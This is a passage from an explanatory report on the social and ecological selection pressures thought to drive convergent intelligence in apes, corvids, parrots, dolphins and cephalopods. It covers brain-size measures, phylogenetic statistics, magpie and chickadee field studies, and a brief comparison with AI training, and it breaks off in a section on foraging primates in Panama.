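# Ecological and social selection pressures behind convergent animal intelligence, and what they imply for AI

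## The animals that converged and how their evolution is studied

In convergent evolution, separate lineages evolve similar traits that their common ancestor lacked. Birds, bats and insects each evolved wings this way. Many biologists think intelligence also evolved convergently, because great apes, crows, parrots, dolphins and, in some respects, octopuses seem to have separately evolved large brains and flexible problem solving. The usual explanation is that these animals faced similar selection pressures. A selection pressure is a feature of the environment, including other animals, that causes organisms with some heritable traits to leave more offspring than organisms without them. For intelligence, biologists have proposed life in groups, the search for food, the handling of objects and tools, changing conditions, and the chance to learn from others. The subject also bears on artificial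 intelligence, because engineers now build systems that solve hard problems without this evolutionary history.

### The lineages

The great apes are chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans and humans. Corvids are the crow family, about 120 species that include ravens, rooks, jackdaws, magpies and jays. Parrots include the cockatoos and the kea, a mountain parrot from New Zealand. Dolphins are toothed whales, as are killer whales and sperm whales. Cephalopods are molluscs that include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish.

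Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs (2014), in *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills*, averaged the published estimates and got 296 million years, while Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, give 324 million. Dolphins and apes split much later, about 95 million years ago. The 2014 averages put the split between corvids and parrots at about the same time, which would make a crow and a parrot roughly as distantly related as a dolphin and a chimpanzee.

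Cephalopods are the outliers. Their line split from that of the vertebrates more than 550 million years ago, according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the perception of time. Unlike the other four groups, most cephalopods are solitary and short-lived, and many species breed once and then die, as *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) describes. Some are cannibals. Yet octopuses escape from aquarium tanks, unscrew jar lids and carry shells as shields.

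Crows and chimpanzees diverged long ago, but that alone does not establish that their abilities evolved convergently. Both could in principle have inherited them from their lizard-like common ancestor. One reason to doubt this is that the abilities are unevenly spread among that ancestor's descendants. Pigeons can master surprisingly hard tasks, but Güntürkün and colleagues report that they need more trials than corvids or parrots and are worse at transferring what they have learned. If the common ancestor had the full set of abilities, a great many of its descendants must since have lost it.

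Brain development gives a second reason to think that intelligence evolved independently in birds and mammals. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes a group of studies that *Science* published in February 2025. In one, researchers followed nerve cells through the embryonic development of chickens, mice and geckos. The mature forebrain circuits of birds and mammals looked much alike, but they had formed at different times, in a different order and in different regions of the embryo. The independence is only partial, because birds and mammals share the neurons that damp other neurons' activity and some of the DNA that guides forebrain development.

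### The shared cognitive profile

Emery and Clayton (2004), in *The Mentality of Crows*, compared corvids with apes and proposed that both have a "tool kit" of four abilities: causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection, or thinking ahead. A later review of corvids and parrots, *Convergent evolution of complex cognition*, lists the same four. Osvath and colleagues, who also cover dolphins, add unusually complex social skills. In this report, the "shared cognitive profile" means the combined list of causal reasoning, flexible behaviour, planning, imagination and complex social skills. The evidence for each comes from particular experiments, and some of the clearest were done with corvids.

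Causal reasoning means working out what makes something happen. Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, wanted food from a bucket at the bottom of a vertical tube. She bent a metal wire into a hook and pulled the bucket up. Wild crows of her species make hooks from twigs, but wire was a new material. Emery and Clayton took her success as a sign that she had some understanding of mechanics.

The best example of flexible behaviour comes from an experiment on western scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. The jays hid crickets, which they prefer but which rot, and peanuts, which keep. Before the jays could return to their food, the experimenters let them discover that crickets were rotting faster than the birds had expected. The jays then went for the peanuts. They had applied a new fact to an existing memory, which is more than repeating a rewarded habit.

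Imagination here means representing a situation that is not in front of the animal. Hand-raised ravens saw meat hanging from a perch on a long string. To get it, a bird had to pull up a length of string, hold it down with a foot, and repeat this several times. Some ravens did so on the first trial, so they had little opportunity to learn by trial and error. They also chose a string with meat over one with a stone, and did not try to fly off with meat that was still tied to the string.

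There is also evidence that ravens plan. In work that Güntürkün and colleagues summarise, the birds turned down a small immediate reward and picked a tool or a token instead. The next day they used the tool, or bartered the token, to get something better.

Scrub jays also show complex social skill. Emery and Clayton let jays hide food either in private or in view of another jay, and later let all of them recover it in private. The jays moved their food to new places only if they had been watched while hiding it. Since the conditions at recovery were identical, the birds must have remembered whether they had been watched. Only jays that had stolen food in the past did this. Emery and Clayton inferred that these jays use their own experience of stealing to anticipate theft by others, and they also counted the result as evidence of imagination and planning.

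Evidence from the other lineages is more varied. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007) describes bottlenose dolphins whose alliances form alliances with one another, and some that use sponges to probe crevices for prey. Cockatoos in Sydney learned to open household bins, and the habit spread from bird to bird across 44 suburbs. Cuttlefish can remember the conditions under which they learned something, according to *Time in mind*, but nobody has completed the whole list for any cephalopod. Direct comparisons are rarer still. In one, ravens took tests psychologists had designed for primates and matched chimpanzees and orangutans on everything except spatial skills.

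Osvath and colleagues treat the similarity as a working hypothesis, knowing that the experiments behind it differ in methods and aims. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that such a list describes one real thing that evolved several times.

### Measures of brain size

Experiments like these exist for only a small share of species, so most tests of evolutionary explanations use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. Researchers disagree about how well brain size reflects intelligence, and there are several ways to measure brain size.

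Absolute brain size is simply mass or volume. It tends to rise with body size, and so whales and elephants come out on top. Relative brain size is brain size compared with what is expected for an animal of that body size. A common version is the encephalisation quotient, or EQ, which the American psychologist Harry Jerison devised. It is the actual brain mass divided by the expected one, and for mammals Jerison took the expected mass, in grams, to be

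0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3)

This formula predicts a brain of about 3,500 grams for a five-tonne elephant and about 195 grams for a 65-kilogram person. Primate researchers often use another measure, the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex (the layered outer part of the mammalian forebrain) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. It does not work for birds or octopuses, which have no neocortex. Researchers can also count neurons, either in the whole brain or in the parts that matter most for flexible behaviour.

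The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of species. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports a count of the cells in one African elephant's brain and compares it with human figures.

| Measure | African elephant | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | about 4,600 g | about one third of that |
| EQ | 1.3 | 7 to 8 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 257 billion | 86 billion |
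| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion |

The elephant has a heavier brain and more total neurons than the human, but a lower EQ and fewer neurons in the cortex. Its cortical count is lower despite the higher total because 97.5% of its neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a large role in controlling movement.

EQ ranks humans first, but it also ranks capuchin monkeys above great apes, which are the more flexible animals. Neuron counts work better for birds. A rook's brain weighs the same as that of a marmoset, a small monkey, but has three times as many neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that in mammals includes the cortex. This only partly explains how a brain of a few grams can support the behaviour described above, since a raven has about 1.2 billion such neurons and a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion. Güntürkün and colleagues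 suspect that the number of neurons between the sensory and motor systems matters most. Crows have close to as many of these as a chimpanzee has in its prefrontal cortex. They concede that this comparison favours the crow, because chimpanzees also have neurons of this kind elsewhere.

Brains consume many calories, and larger ones take longer to develop. A lineage should therefore evolve a large brain only where having one leads to more surviving offspring despite these disadvantages.

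### Testing an explanation across species

A biologist who suspects that group life enlarged brains can check whether brain size correlates with group size across many species. But species are not independent data points. Suppose ten closely related species live in groups and have large brains, while ten others, closely related to each other, live alone and have small ones. An ordinary regression would treat these as twenty independent observations and show a strong correlation. If the first ten inherited both traits from a single ancestor, though, large brains and group life came together only once, which is weak evidence that group life enlarged brains.

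A phylogenetic comparative method is a statistical test across species that allows for related species being similar by descent. The one in widest use for brain size is phylogenetic generalised least squares, or PGLS. The researcher begins with a family tree whose branches have known lengths, and fits an equation such as

log(brain size) = a + b × log(body size) + c × (group size) + error

The body-size term makes this a test of relative brain size. The number of interest is c, which measures how brain size varies with group size among animals of equal body size. So far this is ordinary regression, and the difference lies in the errors, the amounts by which species depart from the fitted line. Ordinary regression assumes that one species' error has no connection with another's. PGLS assumes that the errors of two species resemble each other in proportion to the history they shared before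 they split:

covariance of the errors of species i and j = σ² × λ × t

Here t is the length of that shared history and σ² is the rate at which the trait drifts. The researcher estimates λ from the data, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. When λ is 0, ancestry makes no difference and the result is the same as in ordinary regression, as *Comparative Analysis of Classic Brain Component Sizes in Relation to Flightiness* explains. When λ is 1, the correction applies in full, which assumes that traits drift at random along each branch of the tree. In the imaginary case above, a λ near 1 would make the twenty species count as little more than a single comparison.

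Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, use a typical method. They modelled brain size in up to 59 species from the songbird group that includes crows, with separate equations for ecological predictors (migration, environmental variability, breadth of diet), social predictors (group foraging, cooperative breeding) and both together. The predictors that mattered changed with the choice of data and variables, a problem that affects much of this literature.

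Even a robust correlation doesn't establish what caused what. If c is clearly positive, group life may have selected for larger brains, or larger brains may have let animals keep track of more companions and so live in larger groups. A rich food supply may instead have supported both larger brains and larger groups. PGLS corrects for shared ancestry, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

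Ravens show that causation could run the other way. They live in deserts, in the Himalayas and in large cities, and nest on cliffs, in trees, on buildings or on the ground. Osvath and colleagues argue that such animals use their flexibility to make many environments habitable. If so, large brains and variable habitats could be correlated because clever birds spread into difficult places, even if living there did not make them clever.

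One remedy is to start with a mechanism. Basava and colleagues took a mathematical model of how brains, knowledge and food supply evolve together, preregistered its predictions, and then compared them with data on 79 cephalopod species. A successful prediction is better evidence than a correlation found by searching the data, because the prediction could have failed. They still do not interpret their results as causal, because other models might predict the same pattern.

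### Selection and training

Engineers produce AI systems by a different process. An artificial neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, which determine what output it gives for any input. The engineers choose a training objective: the quantity that training adjusts the network to reduce or increase. For a language model in its first stage of training, this is the error it makes in predicting the next piece of a text. They then apply gradient descent, which means repeated small changes to the network's weights in the direction that most reduces its error. For each weight w, one step is

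new w = old w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Natural selection also builds complex things out of small changes, but nobody chooses its objective. It works through differences in how many offspring whole animals leave, and those animals must supply the food and time their brains require. Gradient descent changes a single network directly, using electricity that people supply. Explanations of why crows and apes are intelligent may therefore apply to machines only partly, or not at all. That depends on whether the proposed pressures produced the cognitive profile these animals share and, if they did, on what this implies for systems trained differently.

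## Social life as a selection pressure

The social intelligence hypothesis is the claim that dealing with other group members selected for intelligence. Its modern form owes much to the American primatologist Alison Jolly, who published *Lemur Social Behavior and Primate Intelligence* in 1966 after watching wild lemurs in Madagascar. The lemurs lived in groups much like those of monkeys but did far worse than monkeys on problems involving objects. Jolly concluded that group life probably came first in primate history and that intelligence developed within it. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) traces the idea to a 1953 paper by Chance and Mead, but gives most of the credit for the research that followed to the British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey.

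Humphrey's essay *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976) observed that apes solved hard problems in laboratories, yet feeding themselves in the wild did not seem to demand so much intelligence. Humphrey thought that living with other apes did. He compared social life to chess, where a player's plan has to allow for an opponent who is also planning. A chimpanzee's rival, unlike a nut it is trying to open, changes its behaviour in response to what the chimpanzee does. Social pressure could therefore grow along with the intelligence it selects for, which is the hypothesis's main appeal as an explanation of very large brains.

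Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the competitive side of the idea in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which stressed deceit and manipulation among groupmates. In the 1990s Robin Dunbar turned the idea into a claim about brain size, the social brain hypothesis. He emphasized what holds a group together rather than conflict within it. He reported that monkeys and apes with a higher neocortex ratio live in larger groups, but later analyses of primate diets put this pattern in doubt.

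### What makes company difficult

These authors share a hypothesis but disagree about which social problem is hard. Byrne and Whiten think it is deception. An animal that finds food near a stronger groupmate may lose it, so it benefits from hiding the food or giving no sign of having found it. The scrub jays that moved their food after another jay had watched them hide it were solving this kind of problem. Once some animals deceive, groupmates that detect the deception eat better than those that don't. Deceivers then have to be subtler to benefit, which in turn makes deception harder to detect.

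The problem Dunbar describes is how animals in a group coordinate. The group protects its members from predators only if they stay together, but they compete for the same food and may want to move at different times. The number of relationships also grows much faster than the group. A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of five has 10 pairs and a group of fifty has 1,225. Keeping track of who supports whom therefore gets harder with each newcomer, and every change of loyalty makes some of what the others know out of date. This argument depends on the animals tracking one another as individuals, which many animals that live in herds or flocks may not do.

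Pair bonds and alliances require animals to know a few partners well. Some comparative studies of birds link large brains to long-term monogamy, and one explanation is that partners who raise young together must keep track of each other's actions. When a weak animal can call on allies, its size no longer predicts whether it will win a fight, so its rivals need to know who its allies are. Male bottlenose dolphins take alliances furthest, forming alliances between alliances. Ravens interrupt other ravens' attempts to form bonds.

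Ashton, Kennedy and Radford (2020) argue in *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution* that all of this leaves out rivals from other groups. They call the ability to deal with such rivals "Napoleonic" intelligence. Before a border fight, it helps an animal to know how many opponents there are, whether they are neighbours or strangers, and where earlier fights took place. Numbers matter most when several attackers can gang up on one opponent, while individual strength matters more in a series of duels. A group that judges these odds well will attack when its neighbours are weak, so the neighbours benefit from judging them well too. This pressure can also act on solitary animals, whose intelligence the other versions of the hypothesis cannot easily explain.

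### A model of the arms race

An arms race between minds sounds plausible, but large brains are expensive, and simple behaviour might do just as well. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, tested whether the argument works in principle. They let small neural networks evolve while playing repeated games in which each player either cooperates or defects, meaning that it withholds its help. They ran the simulation separately for two games, with these payoffs:

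| Outcome of a round | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 7 to the defector, 1 to the cooperator | 8 to the defector, 2 to the cooperator |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. An animal faces this situation when it can share food with a companion that may never return the favour. In the snowdrift game, both players benefit if either cooperates, as in a joint hunt, so cooperating with a defector is better than letting the hunt fail. Repetition changes both games because a player can then decide whether to cooperate based on how the other has behaved.

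Each simulated individual had one network. Two input nodes received its own payoff and its opponent's payoff from the previous round. These fed up to ten "cognitive" nodes, each of which computed

activity = s(w₁ × own payoff + w₂ × opponent's payoff + w₃ × stored activity − threshold)

where s is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The stored activity came from a "context" node, which held the cognitive node's previous value and so gave the network a memory. A cognitive node could lack a context node, in which case it had no such term. An output node combined the results into a probability of cooperating. A separate inherited trait fixed the first move, and a network without any cognitive nodes simply repeated that move for ever.

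A population had 50 individuals, and in every generation each played all the others. The simulation then calculated

fitness = mean payoff per round − penalty for the number of neurons

Individuals reproduced asexually in proportion to their fitness. Mutations altered the weights and thresholds of their offspring and sometimes added or removed nodes. McNally and his co-authors ran the simulation ten times for each game, with 50,000 generations per run. They measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and number of neurons within a generation. A positive covariance means individuals with more neurons tended to leave more offspring, despite the fitness penalty for extra neurons.

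The networks evolved strategies familiar from game theory without being programmed to use them. Some played something close to tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Others retaliated only after two or more defections, or cooperated at first and then switched to defecting. Selection for more neurons was strongest when cooperation was spreading beyond the level expected in a one-off game (zero for the prisoner's dilemma and 23% in the snowdrift simulations). A network gains nothing by tracking how others play if everyone defects, but when some players cooperate, a network that can tell them from defectors earns more than one that treats them alike. Once cooperation is common, unconditional cooperators do just as well with fewer neurons. They spread, defectors then exploit them, and the cycle repeats.

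In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence also rose as conditional strategies became more common. Clever opponents made cleverness more valuable, which is the arms race that Humphrey's argument requires. In the prisoner's dilemma, higher average intelligence was associated with slightly less cooperation on average and wider swings between cooperation and its collapse.

The result depends on what the model leaves out. The game was the only source of payoffs, so the simulation could not show that companions matter more than food. The networks received no information about who the opponent was and could not choose partners, which removes most of what Dunbar thought made social life difficult. The model measured intelligence by the number of neurons, with a maximum of twenty. Brosnan, Salwiczek and Bshary, in *The interplay of cognition and cooperation*, cite Robert Axelrod and William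 Hamilton's remark that even bacteria could in principle play tit for tat, although Brosnan and her colleagues know of no documented case. Repeated cooperation can favour somewhat larger networks over very small ones, but even the larger networks are far simpler than a raven's brain.

### Magpies in large and small groups

Most tests of the hypothesis compare brain sizes across species, so they face the problems of ancestry and causation described earlier. Another approach is to give cognitive tests to members of one species that live in groups of different sizes. *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness* (Ashton, Ridley and colleagues, 2018) reports such tests on wild Australian magpies in the suburbs of Perth. Despite the name, these birds are not corvids. They defend territories in stable groups and help to raise one another's young.

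The team tested 56 birds from 14 groups of 3 to 12 members, using grated mozzarella as the reward. In a test of self-control, a bird had to walk round to the open end of a transparent tube instead of pecking at the cheese through its wall. In the second task, it had to learn which of two shades of blue marked a lid with food underneath, and in the third, a day later, it had to learn the opposite rule. The fourth task required it to remember which of eight covered wells held food. Birds from larger groups did better on all four tasks, and group size predicted their scores better than body size, foraging efficiency or wariness of new objects. Birds that were good at one task tended to be good at the others, and a single factor accounted for 64.6% of the variation. When the team repeated the tests two weeks later with differently coloured equipment, the birds' scores were similar.

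Young birds' scores were unrelated to group size 100 days after they left the nest. At 200 and 300 days, those in larger groups did better, although the samples had shrunk to 15 and 10 birds. More than 82% of chicks have fathers from outside the group, so large genetic differences between groups are unlikely. The pattern more probably arises because growing up among many companions trains a bird. In *Smarter through group living?*, Smulders (2018) stresses that this differs from claiming that large groups select for cleverer birds over generations. He also asks whether the common factor is cognitive at all, or reflects how much a bird wants the food.

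Among 22 females with breeding records, those with higher scores hatched more clutches a year, and more of their young survived to independence, regardless of group size. Selection could therefore act on magpie cognition if the differences are heritable. But the social intelligence hypothesis also requires cognition to benefit animals more in large groups than in small ones, which these records do not show. The link between cognition and breeding success is also unusual. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) reports that, in a review of such within-species studies, 70% had detected no effect of cognitive performance on fitness.

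Later work on the same population examined interactions within groups. In *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024) recorded who attacked, chased or sang with whom, and tested how quickly the birds learned which lid colour hid food. Birds in larger groups again learned faster. So did birds that often received aggression, but those involved in aggression with many different groupmates learned more slowly. Frequent victims may have more need to learn which calls and postures come before an attack, though temperament or stress could also explain the pattern. *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* (2025) reports that young birds attacked by more groupmates scored higher at 300 days, and that these interactions predicted performance better than group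 size did. This is hard to reconcile with the slower learning of adults that had aggressive relationships with more groupmates.

In *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026) also used magpies to test the idea about outsiders. They watched 89 adults for a total of 428 hours and counted their encounters with other groups and other species. Neither count predicted scores on four food-based tasks. In a smaller experiment with 17 birds, the team played recordings of one or three unfamiliar magpies singing. Birds with more experience of other groups showed a bigger difference in alertness between the two recordings. The birds may have been judging length or loudness, since three singers were louder and sang for longer. Either way, the experience seems to have improved a particular skill but not learning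 in general.

That distinction matters because most of the shared cognitive profile is not social. Social pressure might produce animals that understand their companions and little else. Magpies in this population that did better on tests of learning and memory for places were not reliably better at remembering where someone else had hidden food, which Blackburn's team treats as a social skill. Yet in 2018, performance on non-social tasks improved with group size. This may be because learning from experience and holding back a first impulse are useful in dealing with both companions and food.

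### Evidence from other species

All the magpie results come from one suburban population and overlapping teams of researchers. Evidence from elsewhere is broadly favourable to the social intelligence hypothesis but uneven. *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) combined 584 effect sizes from 103 studies, covering 17 orders of animals. It found support in comparisons between and within species and in studies of development. The strength of support did not differ significantly between studies of brains and studies of behaviour, or between captive and wild animals.

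This makes it unlikely that the association between sociality and cognition is peculiar to magpies or primates. It doesn't establish why the association exists, because pooling correlations does not remove a hidden cause they share, such as diet. Studies of development can avoid that problem by assigning animals to different social conditions. In the 2018 review by Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 19 of 22 listed studies reported that more social surroundings went with better cognition or more developed brains. But several of them compared animals kept in groups with animals kept alone. Isolation is stressful for a social species, so the isolated animals may have performed poorly because of that stress rather than because they lacked the cognitive demands of group life.

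Macaques allow a more precise test of which kind of social life matters, because closely related species live in similar groups but differ in how group members treat each other. Rhesus macaques have steep hierarchies and fight fiercely, while Barbary macaques are more tolerant and form more coalitions. If competition drives social cognition, rhesus macaques should be better at reading others, and if cooperation does, Barbary macaques should be.

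In *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025) tested 60 male rhesus and 40 male Barbary macaques that ranged freely in large enclosures or on an island. Theory of mind means attributing knowledge, goals and other mental states to others. In one task, a person looked up and the experimenters recorded whether the monkey looked up too. In another, the person watched a piece of fruit roll into a box, then reached into either that box or an empty one. Monkeys looked for about 4.0 seconds when she reached into the wrong box and 2.9 seconds when she reached into the right one, which suggests that they expected her to act on what she had seen. A third task similarly tested whether they expected her to keep reaching for the object she had wanted before.

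The two species responded alike in all three tasks, although rhesus macaques were much bolder, with 41% approaching a strange toy compared with 8% of Barbary macaques. More of the tolerant Barbary macaques passed every task (35%, compared with 12% of rhesus macaques), but passing required only a score above zero. A monkey responding at random would have up to a 50% chance of passing each task, so as many as one in eight might pass all three by luck, about the same proportion as among the rhesus macaques. A combined score for the three tasks showed no difference between the species.

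The study counts against the idea that either competition or cooperation is the key factor. The same ability to judge what another monkey knows could help a rhesus macaque steal food and a Barbary macaque find a grooming partner. The study is weaker evidence about group life as a whole, because both species live in large mixed-sex groups with many relatives and non-relatives.

### When company makes life easier

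Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025), in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, question the assumption behind most of this work that living with others is inherently difficult. They treat cognition as a means of reducing uncertainty, which is high when several outcomes are about equally likely. Companions can add uncertainty, but they also reduce it. An animal that hears an alarm call learns about a predator it has not seen and can flee without knowing who called. Termites build elaborate mounds by following simple local rules, though no termite has a plan of the whole mound.

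On this view, group life selects for intelligence only when the same individuals meet repeatedly, behave differently from one another and have conflicting interests. In one species of paper wasp, several queens share a nest and compete, and these wasps recognise individual faces. Queens of a closely related species nest alone and do not recognise individual faces. The magpies also fit this view, because several females breed in each group and many group members are unrelated. Pied babblers, by contrast, live in family groups in which one dominant pair breeds and relatives help, and their group size had no relation to performance on similar tests. Woodpeckers that live in large, stable, cooperative groups have smaller brains than other woodpeckers, which is the reverse of what a simple version of the social brain hypothesis predicts.

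Pair bonds are ambiguous for the same reason. Two birds that depend entirely on each other for their offspring share almost all their interests, and each benefits from being predictable to the other. Hahn and co-authors suggest that the difficulty may lie in balancing this bond against relationships with other birds. In an experiment with wild jackdaws, automatic feeders rewarded birds for feeding alongside members of an assigned group. The jackdaws soon switched to feeding companions that earned them more food, but they stayed with their mates even when this earned them less.

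The jackdaws' choices also changed the social environment of every other bird at the feeders. Unlike physical conditions such as a cold winter, a society is formed by the decisions of the animals in it. Animals with better memories can maintain more varied relationships, which may produce societies that require even better memories. These animals can also keep to a few reliable partners, which makes their lives more predictable.

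## Finding food as a selection pressure

Every animal has to find food, including those that live alone, so foraging might explain intelligence in species with little social life. According to the ecological intelligence hypothesis, the need to find food and remember where it is selected for intelligence. The American anthropologist Katharine Milton proposed the best-known version in 1981, drawing on research into the diets of wild monkeys. She argued that rainforest fruit varies so much in place and time that animals living on it face a difficult problem every day.

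### Fruit and leaves

Milton compared spider monkeys and howler monkeys, which are similar in body size but have very different diets. *ASPM and the Evolution of Cerebral Cortical Size* reports that in northwestern Costa Rica, howlers spend up to 77% of a month's foraging time eating leaves, while spider monkeys spend up to 78% of theirs eating fruit.

Suppose a monkey's range contains 100 fruit trees, and each has ripe fruit for two weeks a year, at different times. On an average day about four trees have ripe fruit, so a monkey that picked trees at random would find food at roughly one in 26. A monkey that remembers where the trees are spends less time searching for them, but most will still have no ripe fruit when it arrives. If it also remembers when each one ripens, it can go almost directly to a tree with ripe fruit. A leaf eater in the same forest gains much less from remembering this,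 because nearly every tree has leaves.

Memory helps here only because the fruit is scattered but fairly regular. If trees fruited at random, last year's experience would be useless. *Where and what?* notes that tropical fruiting has some periodicity, which an animal can learn over its lifetime. The food must also be rich enough for a successful trip to make up for the energy the brain uses.

Spider monkeys have relatively large brains, and in experiments they reportedly remember better than squirrel monkeys and macaques. This fits Milton's hypothesis, but it also fits a different explanation.

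### Difficult food and rich food

Fruit is harder to find than leaves, but it is a better source of energy. Brain tissue uses about 20 times as much energy as other body tissue, according to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*. Leaf eaters depend on bacteria to ferment their food, and once their stomachs are full, they have to stop eating while it ferments. Switching to fruit eases that limit. Fruit eaters may therefore have large brains because their diet supplied enough energy, while something else, such as group life, made the extra intelligence useful.

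Researchers often merge the claim that the difficulty of foraging selected for cognition with the claim that rich food supplied the energy for larger brains. If the first is true, large-brained species should be better at finding food, and a rich diet that was easy to find should not by itself have enlarged brains. If only the second is true, it does not matter how hard the food was to find. The anthropologist Alex DeCasien told Smithsonian Magazine that a better diet makes a larger brain possible but does not alone explain why one would evolve. She has also suggested, in Scientific American, that the two processes could reinforce each other. *Whatever you want* lists a third possibility, that brains grew first for some other reason and then forced animals to find richer food.

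In 2025 Teja and colleagues, including DeCasien, used the genes of 50 primate species to investigate the order of events. According to Leadbeater and Thornton, the team identified genes linked to both diet and brain size, many of them involved in metabolism or nervous system development. The team then used phylogenetic path analysis, which compares species to test chains of causes. Researchers draw rival diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects, and work out which correlations should disappear under each. For example, if diet affects brain size only by changing selection on certain genes, then diet and brain size should be unrelated among species with equally strong selection on those genes. The team concluded that changes in diet quality had led to stronger selection on genes that drive changes in relative brain size.

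This counts against the idea that brains grew first and diets followed. It is weaker evidence on whether fruit mattered because it was difficult or because it was rich, because diet changes first in both cases. The team tested a hypothesis that combines the two, in which better cognition and senses secure a better diet, which supplies the energy for more brain tissue. Path analysis also can't determine the direction of a simple causal chain on its own, because the chain and its reverse make the same correlations disappear. The direction has to come from other variables or from assumptions.

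Harsh conditions might enlarge brains without selecting for cleverness. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles simulated how human ancestors and their relatives divided energy between the brain, reproduction and the rest of the body. The simulation reproduced many patterns in how their brains grew. But selection in the simulation acted on fertility, and brain size rose with it because development linked the two in challenging environments.

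### Chickadees and their winter stores

A more direct approach is to look for selection within a living population, as the magpie researchers did. This requires showing that the ability is heritable and that it is linked to survival or breeding, and few studies show both. Vámos, McCallum and Shaw (2025), in *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird*, note that research on heritability in wild animals is scarce and its results are mixed.

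The best documented case comes from Vladimir Pravosudov and his colleagues, who study chickadees, small North American songbirds that hide food in autumn and retrieve it in winter. One bird can hide up to 80,000 seeds (Western University, 2024). A bird that cannot find enough of them may die before spring.

Earlier researchers had compared species that store food with species that do not. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* describes their results as equivocal, partly because species differ in many other ways that affect how they do on tests. Pravosudov instead compared black-capped chickadees from Alaska with members of the same species from Colorado, where winters are milder. In laboratory tests he published in 2002, the Alaskan birds stored more food, recovered it more efficiently and had better spatial memory. Their hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering places,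 was also larger and had more neurons. Reviewers had initially called the idea crazy, according to All About Birds' *Harsh Mountain Winters Have Made Chickadees Smarter*.

The team then studied wild mountain chickadees in California's Sierra Nevada. They gave the birds electronic leg tags and hung groups of eight feeders with motorised doors. Each bird could get seeds from only one of the eight, and its score was the number of wrong feeders it tried before reaching the right one. A bird that checked feeders in random order without repeating any would average 3.5 errors. Every bird got its seed in the end, so the test did not give good learners extra food.

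Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues compared the spatial memory scores of 227 chickadees with how long they lived (*Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, 2024). The birds lived 2.1 years on average. The team's statistical model predicts 3.1 years for birds with the best spatial memory and 1.2 years for those with the worst. Since chickadees breed once a year and lay about seven eggs, two extra years could mean 14 more eggs. Selection is strongest in a bird's first winter, but the link between memory and lifespan remained when the team excluded birds that died that winter.

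Earlier work by the same group found that spatial memory is highly heritable in these birds. It may also affect mating. In a study that eLife announced in 2026, males with better spatial memory sired more young and fledged heavier chicks.

Health might explain part of the correlation, because researchers cannot assign wild birds a good or bad memory. A sickly chickadee could both learn slowly and die young, but it should then also do badly on other learning tests, and the results do not show this. After four days the team switched each bird to a different feeder, so it had to stop visiting the old one and learn a new location. Psychologists often use this task, called reversal learning, to measure flexibility. Among the 207 birds that took both tests, scores on one were unrelated to scores on the other, and reversal learning did not predict lifespan.

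### How narrow the selected ability is

Harsh winters therefore seem to select for spatial memory without making chickadees more flexible. Their wider family shows a similar split between spatial memory and flexibility. Most of its species store food, and *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* (Brodin, 2025) describes these as specialists in spatial memory, with a hippocampus that is larger in species that depend more on stored food. The European great tit doesn't store food, but it is the innovative member of the family and learns well by watching others.

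*Heliconius* butterflies are an even narrower case. They feed on pollen and have to remember routes between widely spaced plants, and the brain structures they use for learning have greatly expanded. Leadbeater and Thornton report that these butterflies have better long-term memory than related species for what they see but not for what they smell.

Some animals that store food also have broader abilities, such as the scrub jays that worked out when their crickets would rot. But most members of the chickadee family store food without being known for such abilities, so storing alone is unlikely to have produced them in jays. Varied diets may be more important. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* summarises a comparison of 567 animals from 36 species. Species with more varied diets, especially among primates, did better on tests of self-control, including the transparent tube test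 given to the magpies. Group size did not explain the pattern. Among pheasants, however, individuals that did badly on such tests ate a wider range of foods.

The pressures of finding food and living in groups may also be harder to separate than the two hypotheses suggest. Carrie Branch, one of the chickadee researchers, told Western University that she thinks the birds' specialised abilities result from their dominance hierarchy, though her team is still testing this.

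### Fruit eaters in Panama

Another objection to foraging explanations of primate brains is that all mammals have to find food, so foraging can explain why primates have larger brains only if primates do something different from other mammals. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* makes this point, and *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter* (Hirsch, Kays and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it on Barro Colorado Island in Panama.

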